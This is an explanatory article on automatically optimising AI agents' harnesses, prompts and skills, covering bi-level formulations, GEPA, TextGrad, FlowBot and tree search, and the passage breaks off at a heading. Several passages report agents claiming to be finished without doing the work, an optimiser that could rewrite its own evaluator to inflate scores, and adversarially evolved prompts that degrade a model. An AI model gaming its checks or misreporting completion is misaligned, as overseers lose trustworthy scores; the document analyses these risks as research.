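# AI agents that optimise other agents' prompts and code, and the risks when the optimiser can change itself

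## What is an agent's harness, and why have another agent rewrite it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, search a database or recall yesterday's conversation unless other software does these things and puts the results into its input. An AI agent is a language model together with that other software, which engineers call the harness (or scaffold). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known agents that write and repair computer programs. Engineers at first built harnesses by hand. By 2026 there were systems in which one agent reads the records of another agent's work and rewrites that agent's harness.

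In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the cycle that turns a model into an agent. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one long prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the command `ls` to list the files in a folder. The model only writes the request, so the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls. The harness also has to keep the prompt within the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can handle at once. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold.

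A model's performance can vary greatly with its harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark between harnesses around the same model. A smaller experiment suggests how such gaps arise. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash a bare harness of 142 lines and 40 real bugs to fix in open-source software. The model fixed two, and in most runs it used up its twelve turns re-reading large files that the harness had pasted into the prompt in full. After an automatic search had improved the harness, the same model fixed 16. The original harness was very crude, so a mature product would have much less to gain.

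### The parts that can change

Definitions of a harness vary in scope. Lee and colleagues define it as the code that determines what to store, retrieve and show to the model. The AI researcher Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, also includes permission controls and the checking of results. The broader definition is more useful here because changing any of these can alter what the agent does.

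Take an invented agent that answers questions from a company's sales database. A manager asks how many Norwegian customers ordered twice last year, the model writes a database query, the harness runs it, and the model turns the result into a sentence. Its harness has five parts that someone could edit:

- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that opens every prompt, such as "Answer from the database only, and give one figure unless the user asks for more."
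- A skill is a reusable file or folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for one kind of task; this agent has a page on how the finance department defines a quarter, which it loads for questions about revenue.
- Tools are functions that the model can ask the harness to run, here `run_query`, which takes a query and returns at most 100 rows.
- Memory is whatever outlasts a single task, such as a file with a note that the table `orders_old` is out of date.
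- Control code runs the cycle itself, and in this agent it ends the attempt after fifteen queries.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also includes the model itself among the things that can change. Changing the model would mean retraining it. Unlike rewriting the harness, this alters the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to a given text.

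### One turn of the outer loop

To improve an agent automatically, someone first has to supply an evaluator, which is a set of tasks and the code that scores the agent's work on them. The database agent's evaluator has 50 questions with known answers, and the agent gets 30 right. Fifty is a realistic number. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Detecting small improvements in a more mature agent requires more tasks or harder ones.

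Each attempt at a task produces a score and a trace, which is a record of what the agent did, including its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the trace from the outcome. A booking agent may end its trace by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Scores can also be misleading. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one the scoring code checked for.

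The outer optimiser is the procedure that proposes, tests and accepts changes. It first runs the inner agent, the one whose harness is being revised, on the 50 tasks. Then a proposer, usually a language model or a coding agent, reads the scores and traces and writes a change to the harness. The optimiser runs the changed agent on the tasks again and applies an acceptance rule, such as "keep the change if the agent solves more tasks than before". The next round starts from whichever version was kept. Researchers often state the task as a two-level optimisation problem because the agent's loop of actions runs inside the optimiser's loop of edits.

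Suppose the traces of the 20 failures show that in eight of them the model guessed the name of a column and guessed wrong. The proposer adds a line to the system prompt:

```diff
  Answer from the database only, and give one figure unless the user asks for more.
+ Before writing a query, list the columns of every table you plan to use.
```

The agent now solves 34 tasks, and the optimiser keeps the line. It did not rescue all eight, since a model can overlook an instruction. In five other failures the model counted the rows that came back from a query without any sign that `run_query` had cut the list off at 100. For this the proposer edits the tool:

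```diff
  def run_query(sql):
      rows = db.execute(sql).fetchall()
-     return format_rows(rows[:100])
+     text = format_rows(rows[:100])
+     if len(rows) > 100:
+         text += f"\nOnly 100 of {len(rows)} rows shown. Use COUNT for totals."
+     return text
```

Edits in published systems are often simple. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes that its optimiser kept for a model called MiniMax M2.5. One adds a prompt instruction to create the required output file early and improve it afterwards. Another turns on a limit in the control code, so that after 50 tool messages the agent receives a warning that it seems stuck in a loop, with advice to sum up the evidence so far and pick the smallest remaining step.

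A prompt edit and a code edit aimed at the same fault can have different results. Some of Shah and Kathrotia's runs ended because the model declared itself finished without having changed or tested anything. One of the optimisers they compared could only write text rules, and its first rule forbade this. On 20 bugs from a project the optimiser had not seen, the model stopped early six times with the rule and three times without it. The difference could be chance, but the rule clearly did not eliminate early stops. Another optimiser could edit code. Its harness did not let the agent finish until it had made a change, the changed files compiled and a test run had succeeded, and early stops fell to zero. When the researchers used that harness with a stronger model, the agent stopped early once, because the check lets it finish on its last turn.

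The database agent's score of 38 out of 50 is weaker evidence of its skill with new questions than it seems. The optimiser kept these two edits because they raised the score on these same 50 tasks, so some of the gain may come from luck or from quirks of the questions. For a fair figure, the company needs held-out tasks, which are used only for the final measurement and never to propose or select changes. The company could set aside another 50 questions for this. Shah and Kathrotia used 12 bugs to find faults and propose edits, eight more to decide which edits to keep, and the remaining 40 only for the final comparison. Papers use the term "held-out" differently, so it is worth checking what each one means. In *Self-Harness*, the "held-out" tasks are hidden from the proposer, but the acceptance rule uses them at every turn to help select the harness, so they are not held-out in the strict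 sense.

### Why give the job to an optimiser

Rewriting a harness is appealing partly because nobody has to train a model. Training requires access to the model's weights, suitable data and a lot of computing power, and the companies with the strongest models mostly sell use of the models without access to the weights. A harness is ordinary text and code that the customer owns. The expense comes from running the agent repeatedly. A typical optimisation run in Lee and colleagues' experiments evaluates about 60 harnesses, which for the database agent would mean 3,000 attempts to answer a question.

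A person can also read the changes. The two edits above are clear to anyone who knows a little programming, whereas nobody can look at a million altered weights and see what they will do. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) shows developers how to build a loop that improves an agent for analysing a fictional company's finances. The loop produces a file of ranked recommendations with the evidence for each, and developers commonly start by approving every change before it takes effect. The advantage is lost if nobody reads the changes, and OpenAI also describes connecting the loop to a workflow that merges and deploys them automatically. Harnesses in commercial use also run to tens of thousands of lines, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, so a reviewer who understands a five-line edit may still not foresee how it affects the rest.

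Tuning a harness by hand is also laborious. People who build agents start from hunches and from using the agent themselves, which Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends before any formal evaluation. They inspect failures, adjust something and try again, and get through only a few designs. When a new model comes out, they have to redo some of that work. Codex already ships with separate instructions for particular models, according to Bolin. The *Self-Harness* experiments show how much models' needs can differ. Zhang and colleagues started three models from the same minimal harness on the same set of command-line tasks and let each model propose its own edits. MiniMax M2.5's harness gained the early output file and the loop warning. Qwen3.5's gained a check for missing software packages and a ban on repeating a failed command word for word. GLM-5's edits mostly aimed to keep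 newly installed tools available from one command to the next. The share of tasks solved rose from 42 to 54 per cent for MiniMax, from 18 to 37 for Qwen and from 46 to 57 for GLM-5, though these figures include the tasks used to select the edits.

Some models may not need a harness of their own. Lee and colleagues found a single harness for mathematics problems that raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that had played no part in the search. Shah and Kathrotia read the literature as showing that checks and other structures written in code carry over between models much better than the wording of prompts. That seems the most likely way to reconcile the two results. The database agent's row-count message should help any model, while the sentence about listing columns might be useless to a model that already lists them. The case for automatic re-tuning is therefore strongest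 for prompts and for thresholds such as "after 50 tool messages".

Researchers have gradually extended the search to more of the harness. In 2022 and 2023 they had language models write many versions of a prompt and kept those that scored best. Weng traces the path from there to structured context, then to workflows (the order in which a program calls a model several times), then to harness code and finally to the optimiser's own code. This order isn't strictly chronological, because the Self-Taught Optimizer was already rewriting optimiser code in 2023. It improved with GPT-4 as its model and got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues introduced search over whole harness programs in March 2026, and they believe it became practical only when coding agents improved around the start of that year.

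### Who edits what

Three arrangements are easily confused. In the oldest, a person edits the harness. For example, an engineer reads the database agent's traces and adds the line about columns. In the second, a fixed optimiser writes that line. People have decided how the optimiser works, and its edits cannot change that. Lee and colleagues' system is of this second kind, and its proposer has written instructions about which files it may modify.

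In the third arrangement, the optimiser can also edit itself. It might change its configuration: the proposer's prompt and tools, the rules for selecting and accepting versions, the evaluator, the budgets, the logs and the permissions. For instance, the database agent's optimiser might rewrite its own prompt so that the proposer reads successful traces as well as failed ones. Every later proposal would then come from the altered proposer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system like this in *Hyperagents*, where the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the modifications are parts of one editable program. They argue that a fixed optimiser is limited in what it can find, and that adding a second optimiser to improve the first only moves the limit up a level.

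Even there, in the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people kept control of the evaluation and the method for choosing which earlier version to build on. *Self-Harness* falls between the second arrangement and the third. The model that proposes edits runs on the harness it is editing, so each accepted edit also changes the agent that will write the next one. The harness is therefore self-modifying, but the model cannot change the evaluator or the acceptance rule. Systems called "self-improving" can differ a great deal in what they are able to change. For the database agent, it matters a lot whether the optimiser may rewrite only its own prompt or also the code that counts the correct answers.

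## In what sense is this a bi-level optimisation problem?

In mathematics, "bi-level" means more than the nesting of the agent's loop inside the optimiser's. A bi-level problem consists of two optimisation problems, and the value of the upper one depends on the solution of the lower one:

$$\max_{h}\; F(h,\, y^*(h)) \qquad \text{where} \qquad y^*(h) \in \arg\max_{y} f(h, y)$$

Someone chooses $h$ to maximise $F$. But $F$ also depends on $y$, which a second party chooses, after seeing $h$, to maximise another quantity, $f$. The star marks that party's best response. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) mentions a farming example. A government offers farmers a payment for keeping their fertiliser use within a certain range, and the farmers then use whatever amount earns them the most. The government cares about pollution, so it has to work out how farmers would respond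 before it can judge any payment. If two amounts of fertiliser are equally profitable, the problem is not fully defined until someone specifies which one the farmers will pick.

*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) treats hyperparameter tuning as a bi-level problem. The upper problem is to choose settings that give a low error on validation data, and the lower problem is to train the model's weights under those settings to give a low error on training data. In meta-learning, the upper problem is to choose something that many tasks share, such as the early layers of a neural network, and the lower problem is to train a small model for each task on top of it.

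### The harness version

With the same letters, the task of improving a harness looks like this:

$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} F(h), \qquad F(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim P_{M,h}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big], \qquad n \le B$$

- $M$ is the model, which stays fixed.
- $h$ is the harness, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harnesses that the optimiser may try.
- $x$ is a task from a collection $D$, such as a question for the database agent.
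- $y$ is the trace of what the agent did on that task. The same agent can act differently on the same task twice, so $P_{M,h}(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible trace.
- $R(x, y)$ is the score, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tasks and traces, which makes $F(h)$ the agent's success rate over endless attempts.
- $n$ is the number of evaluations the optimiser has used, and $B$ is its budget.

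*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the problem in nearly this form. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, include the budget, which was eight evaluations in their main experiments. They also restrict $\mathcal{H}$ so that the optimiser cannot, for example, switch to a stronger model, which would raise the score without improving the harness.

Franceschi and colleagues find good settings by computing a gradient, which indicates how much the validation error would change if each setting changed slightly. They compute it by differentiating through every step of training, which requires the settings to be real numbers and the training steps to be smooth functions. A harness meets neither requirement. The instruction to list the columns of every table is either in the prompt or not, with no values in between, and changing a single character in the code of `run_query` would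 usually break it.

The optimiser also sees only an estimate of $F(h)$. When the database agent goes from 30 to 38 right answers out of 50, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.76, but a second run of the same harness might give 36 or 40. *RRSI* (2026) therefore distinguishes the true score from the empirical one, which is an average over a few runs per task. Picking the highest empirical score tends to favour harnesses that got lucky. More runs would reduce the noise, but each one costs money. Traces partly compensate by giving the proposer information that a score of 0.60 does not, such as a misspelt column name that suggests what to change.

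### An optimiser inside an optimiser

So far the formula has an upper-level problem but no obvious lower-level one. Whether it has one depends on what the inner loop does, and researchers have described quite different systems as having two levels.

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) comes close to the textbook meaning. Its inner loop tunes the training of a small language model. A larger model proposes new settings, a five-minute training run tests them, and the loop keeps them if the validation error falls. After every ten proposals, the outer loop reads the code of this search and writes new Python code that changes how the search works. One of its additions was tabu search, a standard technique that avoids returning to recently tried options. Over 30 proposals, the inner loop alone lowered the error by 0.009 on average, from about 1.1, and the full system lowered it by 0.045. Qu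 and Lu ran each version only three times, and one run of the full system lowered the error by only 0.011. They use "bilevel" in a structural sense, for a "finite-budget, non-differentiable analogue" of the classical problem. Thirty proposals will not find the best possible settings, and the upper variable is a program instead of a list of numbers.

In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), the lower problem is to improve a worker agent's harness, and the upper problem is to design the procedure that improves it. The two levels can also have different objectives. In AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the inner agent tries to raise a score it can see, while the outer loop selects agents using a hidden score.

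### An agent that only does its tasks

In *Turbo Harness* (2026), the "inner loop" runs a candidate harness on some tasks and collects the scores and traces, and the "outer loop" revises the harness. *EMHO* (2026), which improves harnesses for embodied agents, states its goal as a single maximisation over harnesses, then describes its loops in much the same way. *AREX* (2026) uses "bi-level" even more loosely, for a process in which the inner loop researches a question and the outer loop decides whether to accept the answer, refine it or start again. Neither loop rewrites a harness.

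Optimising a harness is black-box search on one level, because running an agent on its tasks does not create a lower optimisation problem. In the harness formula, $y$ is a random trace, whereas in the bi-level definition $y^*(h)$ is the best available response. The database agent produces one trace for the evaluator to score; it does not compare all possible traces and choose the best. The optimiser would face the same problem if the agent were replaced with a sealed box that takes in a harness and returns a noisy score. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), for example, the optimiser makes up to $N$ attempts, each time picking an existing harness, revising it and scoring the result on validation tasks. It then keeps the harness with the highest score and tests it on separate tasks.

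The best reply is that the agent does optimise while it works. It tries a query, reads the error message and tries another, so the trace is a rough solution to the problem of answering the question well. There is good precedent for using rough solutions in bi-level optimisation. Franceschi and colleagues replace the exact lower solution with whatever the training algorithm reaches after a set number of steps, and they regard stopping early as valid in its own right. Fifteen database queries should perhaps count as a lower problem on the same grounds as 100 training steps.

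But that defence requires a lower objective that the steps actually pursue. Franceschi and colleagues' training steps reduce a stated error, and under stated conditions, including a unique best solution to the lower problem, more steps bring the answer closer to the exact one. Nobody has written down an $f$ for the database agent. It cannot see the answer key, and further queries could lead it away from a right answer as easily as towards one. The defence is stronger for an agent that can check its work, such as one that reruns a project's tests after each repair, and it succeeds completely for Srikanth and colleagues' agents, which see a score after each attempt. The boundary is therefore gradual, but ordinary harness optimisation falls on the one-level side. The formulas in *VeRO*, *EMHO* and *Elicitation or Expansion?* all contain a single maximisation. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization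 in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which uses the strict definition, calls the combination of multi-level optimisation with teams of language-model agents nearly unexplored.

If the lower level is a real optimisation problem, a bad score may mean that $h$ is bad or that the inner search stopped too soon, so a fair comparison has to give every inner agent the same search budget. The objectives of the two levels can also conflict. With only one level, there is one stated objective, and the main difficulty is choosing a winner from a few noisy measurements.

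### Structure outside, content inside

Other researchers split the thing they are improving into two parts. The outer loop chooses a structure, such as which files a skill contains, and the inner loop writes the text that goes into it. With $\theta$ for the structure, $\phi$ for the content and $R$ now standing for the overall score, the problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \max_{\phi}\; R(\theta, \phi)$$

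Both levels maximise the same score. Sinha, Pujara and Singh (2024) point out in *Decomposition of Difficulties in Complex Optimization Problems Using a Bilevel Approach* that such a nested problem has the same optimum as the ordinary problem of choosing everything at once. Finding the best content for each structure, and then the best structure, gives the best pair. Ties at the inner level don't affect this optimum, because two contents that are equally good for the inner level are equally good for the outer one.

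The split is therefore a way of organising the search, and it can be useful. Sinha and colleagues took a problem with six variables, gave the three awkward ones to an evolutionary algorithm and left the rest to a standard method for linear problems. They reached a value of −13.417, compared with −11.96 in earlier work (lower is better).

### Tree search over the structure of a skill

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use this split to improve skills. Their outer loop borrows a method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the original skill. Each branch is an edit to its structure, such as moving a reference file into the main instructions, and leads to a new version that can have branches of its own. There are far too many versions to test, so the algorithm grows the tree one version at a time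 in four steps:

1. Selection picks an existing version to build on.
2. Expansion makes one edit to it, which creates a new version.
3. Evaluation gives the new version a score.
4. Backpropagation adds that score to the records of the new version and all its ancestors. Each version $n$ thus has a count $N(n)$ of the tests in its part of the tree and an average score $\bar{Q}(n)$.

Always building on the version with the best average would mean abandoning any branch that had an unlucky start. A common selection rule, known as the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for versions with few tests and picks the highest total:

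$$\mathrm{UCB}(n) = \bar{Q}(n) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{total}}}{N(n)}}$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the counts, and $c$ controls the size of the bonus. Suppose the original skill scores 0.90, an edited version scores 0.92 and a further edit of that version scores 0.88. The original's part of the tree then has three tests averaging 0.90, its child's part has two tests averaging 0.90, and the grandchild's has one test at 0.88. With $c$ at 1.2, a value Huang and colleagues used, the totals are 1.83, 2.04 and 2.49. The algorithm builds next on the grandchild, which has the lowest score but gets the largest bonus because it has the fewest tests.

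Huang and colleagues have a language model analyse the current skill, diagnose why the agent failed and propose one change to the structure. The system discards changes that break the format for skills or make the main file longer than 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A new structure cannot run until it has content, so the inner loop moves the old text into place and rewrites it in a limited number of attempts. It writes new code if the edit changed a script and new instructions if the edit changed a section. When an attempt compares several drafts, the system takes their average improvement, subtracts a penalty for how much they vary, and prefers results for which this pessimistic figure is not negative. It then passes the score of the finished version back to the tree.

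Huang and colleagues tested the method on 120 questions sampled from a set of 1,513 multiple-choice questions about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In one question from the set, a television network has to decide which shows to air, and the answerer has to identify which quantity the network controls. An AI had written the starting skill, which consisted of a main file and a reference file on types of question. The researchers divided the 120 questions into a search set for guiding the edits, a confirmation set for choosing between two configurations of the algorithm, and a test set for the final measurement.

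| Score | Configuration A | Configuration B | Original skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | 0.9434 | 0.9434 | – |
| Confirmation set | 0.8571 | 0.8857 | – |
| Test set | – | 0.9375 | 0.90625 |

The fractions fit sets of 53, 35 and 32 questions, which add up to 120. If those were the sizes, configuration B beat A by 31 questions to 30, and the improved skill beat the original by 30 to 29. A one-question difference is far too small to show that the method works. Huang and colleagues also did not compare the method with a search that edits structure and content together, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether separating them helps.

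The tree search also had little opportunity to make a difference. Configuration B ran for at most six rounds and used a different selection rule, which picks versions at random with a preference for high scores. With the published settings, that preference is so slight that the rule would pick a version scoring 0.95 over one scoring 0.85 only about 51 per cent of the time. Most of the guidance must have come from the language model. Its winning edits were sensible enough. They moved the advice on question types into the main file and added a checklist for identifying the type before answering.

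### FlowBot

*FlowBot* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence on whether splitting the search helps. FlowBot builds a workflow, a series of model calls that each do one step of a task. The outer loop edits a list of short step descriptions, and the inner loop edits the detailed prompt behind each step. A language model drafts the first workflow from a few examples. FlowBot then goes through the training data once, five examples at a time. For each batch, it revises the list of steps once and the prompts five times, then repeats the cycle. At the end, it keeps the workflow with the best validation score.

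Both loops rely on "textual gradients", which are a language model's written comments about what should have been different. For the prompts, the model comments on the last step first and works backwards, as backpropagation does in a neural network. In one example, the workflow had to find out when a basketball captain's university was founded. The outer loop had already expanded the workflow from four steps to six, adding one to identify the university and another to look up facts about it. The workflow correctly found Bucknell and 1846, but a later verification step wrongly connected the captain with Kentucky and changed the answer to 1865. The model commented that the verification step needed better cross-checking, and the inner loop rewrote its prompt accordingly.

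However, these comments are not derivatives, and they can be wrong. The step that extracted 1846 had worked correctly, but the comment on it relied on the verification step's false objection and suggested adding confidence scores and warnings to avoid passing on an inaccurate answer.

Yu and colleagues tested FlowBot on ten benchmarks. On four, they compared it with methods that improve the prompts of a workflow designed by people, using GPT-4.1 mini throughout. FlowBot averaged 69.8 per cent, and the best of the other methods, a version of the prompt optimiser GEPA, averaged 68.7. FlowBot scored higher on the two benchmarks that involve looking up facts and lower on following instructions and protecting private information. On the other six, they compared it with AFlow, which uses tree search over workflows written as code and does not separate structure from content. FlowBot averaged 84.8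 per cent and AFlow 80.5, with most of the difference coming from two benchmarks. On one of these, a set of school mathematics problems, AFlow scored 86 in Yu and colleagues' rerun, although its creators had reported 93.5 with other models. FlowBot needed about $48 of model calls to reach its best validation scores, compared with $131 for AFlow.

The most relevant test removed parts of FlowBot one at a time. Yu and colleagues ran it on two forms of a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. In one form the agent has to search Wikipedia, and in the other it receives the passages it needs. The scores, in per cent, are averages over five runs:

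| Version of FlowBot | Searches Wikipedia | Receives passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| Structure and prompts revised together | 61.7 | 79.3 |
| Prompts revised, first structure kept | 60.1 | 72.1 |
| All prompts revised at once | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Separating the levels added eleven points when the agent had to search and less than one when it did not. Yu and colleagues call the separation crucial, but only the results with search support that. The objective was the same in every row, so the results illustrate Sinha and colleagues' point that the split does not change the optimum and may or may not make it easier to find.

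### What has to stay fixed

All these methods compare candidates using $F$, or a score that stands in for it. The comparison makes sense only if $F$ is the same function for every $h$, so the model, the tasks and the scoring code must stay fixed while the harness changes. Ursekar and colleagues enforce this with file permissions that stop the optimiser from editing tests, reference answers or evaluation code.

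If an edit to the database agent's harness also changed the script that counts right answers, a rise from 38 to 45 could mean a better agent or a more lenient script, and the harness with the highest score might not be the best. An optimiser that can alter its own objective is solving a different problem from the one in the formula. Qu and Lu's outer loop rewrites only the inner loop's search code, but they list evaluators among the parts that future systems of this kind could modify.

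## How are an agent's prompts and skills rewritten automatically?

When the model and the evaluator stay fixed, optimisers differ mainly in how they use scores and traces to improve the text. The simplest kind shows the proposer only earlier prompts and their scores. The standard example is OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). For the database agent, the proposer would read a list of earlier system prompts, each with the number of questions the agent answered correctly using it, and a request for a better one. The optimiser scores the new prompt, adds it to the list with its score, and asks again.

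This can work because a language model can often identify what the better prompts have in common. But without traces, the proposer has to guess what went wrong, and testing each guess takes another 50 attempts.

### Written criticism in place of gradients

ProTeGi, another method from 2023, gives the proposer more information by having a model first criticise the current prompt in words. The model then edits the prompt to address the criticism. Pryzant and colleagues called this "gradient descent", after the usual way of training neural networks. ProTeGi also keeps several of the best prompts in each round instead of one.

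*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to programs that call a model several times. Suppose the database agent calls a model once to write the query and again to turn the rows into a sentence, and the sentence gives 100 customers when the right number is 240. TextGrad treats the program as a graph in which each text depends on earlier ones, and works backwards from a comment on the final answer. At each step, a model receives a result, the comments on that result and one of the inputs that produced it, and writes a comment on that input. The comment on the sentence might be "the count is too low", the comment on the rows "the list stops at exactly 100, which suggests a limit", and the comment on the first call's prompt "ask for a count instead of a list". Another model call then uses the comments on the prompt to rewrite it.

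FlowBot's comments follow the same backward order, which comes from backpropagation, so one fault in the final answer leads to separate advice for every part that contributed to it. According to *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025), an optimiser can also join comments from several rounds, much as some methods for training neural networks accumulate past gradients.

It breaks down at the point where the optimiser uses the comment. Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights $\theta$ by

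$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is a small step size and $\nabla L$ is the gradient, with one number per weight. If $L$ is smooth and the gradient is not zero, a small enough step is certain to reduce the error. A comment like "ask for a count" has no such guarantee. A model wrote it after seeing a few failures, it has no size, and the new prompt may fail questions that the old one got right. It need not indicate which words to change, either. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds a step for this, in which the model first marks the parts of the prompt that it holds responsible for the errors and then rewrites only those.

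In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used experiments and case studies to show that textual-gradient methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. It seems safer to treat a textual gradient as a hypothesis about what went wrong, which the optimiser has to test.

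### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written diagnosis with a good deal of testing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that stores many versions of an agent and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a stored version to build on.
2. Pick one of its prompts. If the agent has several, they take turns.
3. Run that version on a small random batch of training tasks, and collect the traces, the scores and any text that the evaluator produced on the way to a score.
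4. Have a model read all this beside the current prompt, work out what in the prompt led to the successes and failures, and write a new prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same batch, and discard it if the score has not risen.
6. Otherwise store it, note its parent, and score it on every task in a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score on the validation set. The evaluator's text in step 3 gives the proposer useful information, much of which is normally discarded. For example, a program that fails to compile scores 0, but the proposer can learn why from the compiler's error message.

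Rewriting can make a prompt much longer. One of Agrawal and colleagues' agents answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and the prompt for the second search began as a single line instructing the model to write a query from a question and a summary. The evolved prompt is about a page long. It contains an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, a warning against simply rephrasing the question, and an example. In the example, the summary gives the population of one small parish but the question is about a wider region, so the query should ask about the whole Madeira archipelago.

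The rule for step 1 is the most distinctive part. Suppose the database agent has four versions and a validation set of four questions, each marked from 0 to 1 with partial credit:

| Version | Orders | Customers | Stock | Foreign refunds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.575 |
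| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.375 |

GEPA looks for the best score in each column, whereas an optimiser that always built on the best average would choose B every time. B is best on orders and stock, B and C tie for best on customers, and D is best on refunds. A is best on nothing, so GEPA will not build on it, although its average is higher than D's. GEPA then drops C, because B does at least as well on every question and better on some. That leaves B and D, neither of which beats the other on every question. This set is called a Pareto front. GEPA picks the next parent from it at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score. B has the top score on three questions and D on one, so D has a one-in-four chance of being picked.

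GEPA returns the version with the best average, so D could not be the final output as it stands. D is worth keeping because its prompt probably contains something that B's lacks, such as a rule to convert each refund at the exchange rate on the day of the sale. Adding the missing advice about orders to D may be easier than rediscovering the currency rule from B. An optional step called merge can also combine two lineages by taking one prompt from each. However, when scores are noisy, one lucky answer to a hard question can keep a poor version on the front.

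Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, changing only how GEPA chose which version to revise. The mean score rose from 48.8 to 54.9 when GEPA always revised the version with the best average, to 54.0 when it kept the four best versions, and to 61.3 with the Pareto rule.

A published run shows less contrast than the invented table. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve a one-line prompt for mathematics problems. The original scored 0.859 on the validation tasks, its child 0.868 and its grandchild 0.919. Two further proposals failed on their small batch, so they skipped the full validation. A last version scored 0.912 and stayed on the Pareto front because it did better on some tasks. The grandchild became the final prompt.

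### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to rewriting the prompt. It changes the model's weights so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more likely. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form that makes several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a task) on each benchmark. The scores for Qwen3 8B are percentages:

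| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
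| Mean | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA improved scores by 9.6 points on average and GRPO by 3.7, though GRPO did better on AIME, a set of only 30 competition problems. The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts", comes from the instruction-following benchmark and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used before it found its best prompt. Over the whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. It used most of them to compare versions of the prompt, and the proposer needed to learn from only 79 to 737.

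This is good evidence that reading traces is an efficient way to learn from a few thousand attempts, but weaker evidence that GEPA beats reinforcement learning in general. Agrawal and colleagues note that GRPO training often takes up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so stopping at 24,000 may have cut it short. Counting rollouts also leaves out the compute the proposer uses.

GEPA also did well against other prompt optimisers. With GPT-4.1 mini on the same six benchmarks, it raised the mean score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad reached 59.1. When GPT-4.1 mini used prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B, the mean was 62.0, so most of the gain carried over. That is better than one would expect from Shah and Kathrotia's view that prompt wording tends not to transfer between models.

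The researchers also ran the search in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered the score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into ordinary instructions. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its replies with the answer placeholder instead of an actual answer.

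### Later tests of GEPA

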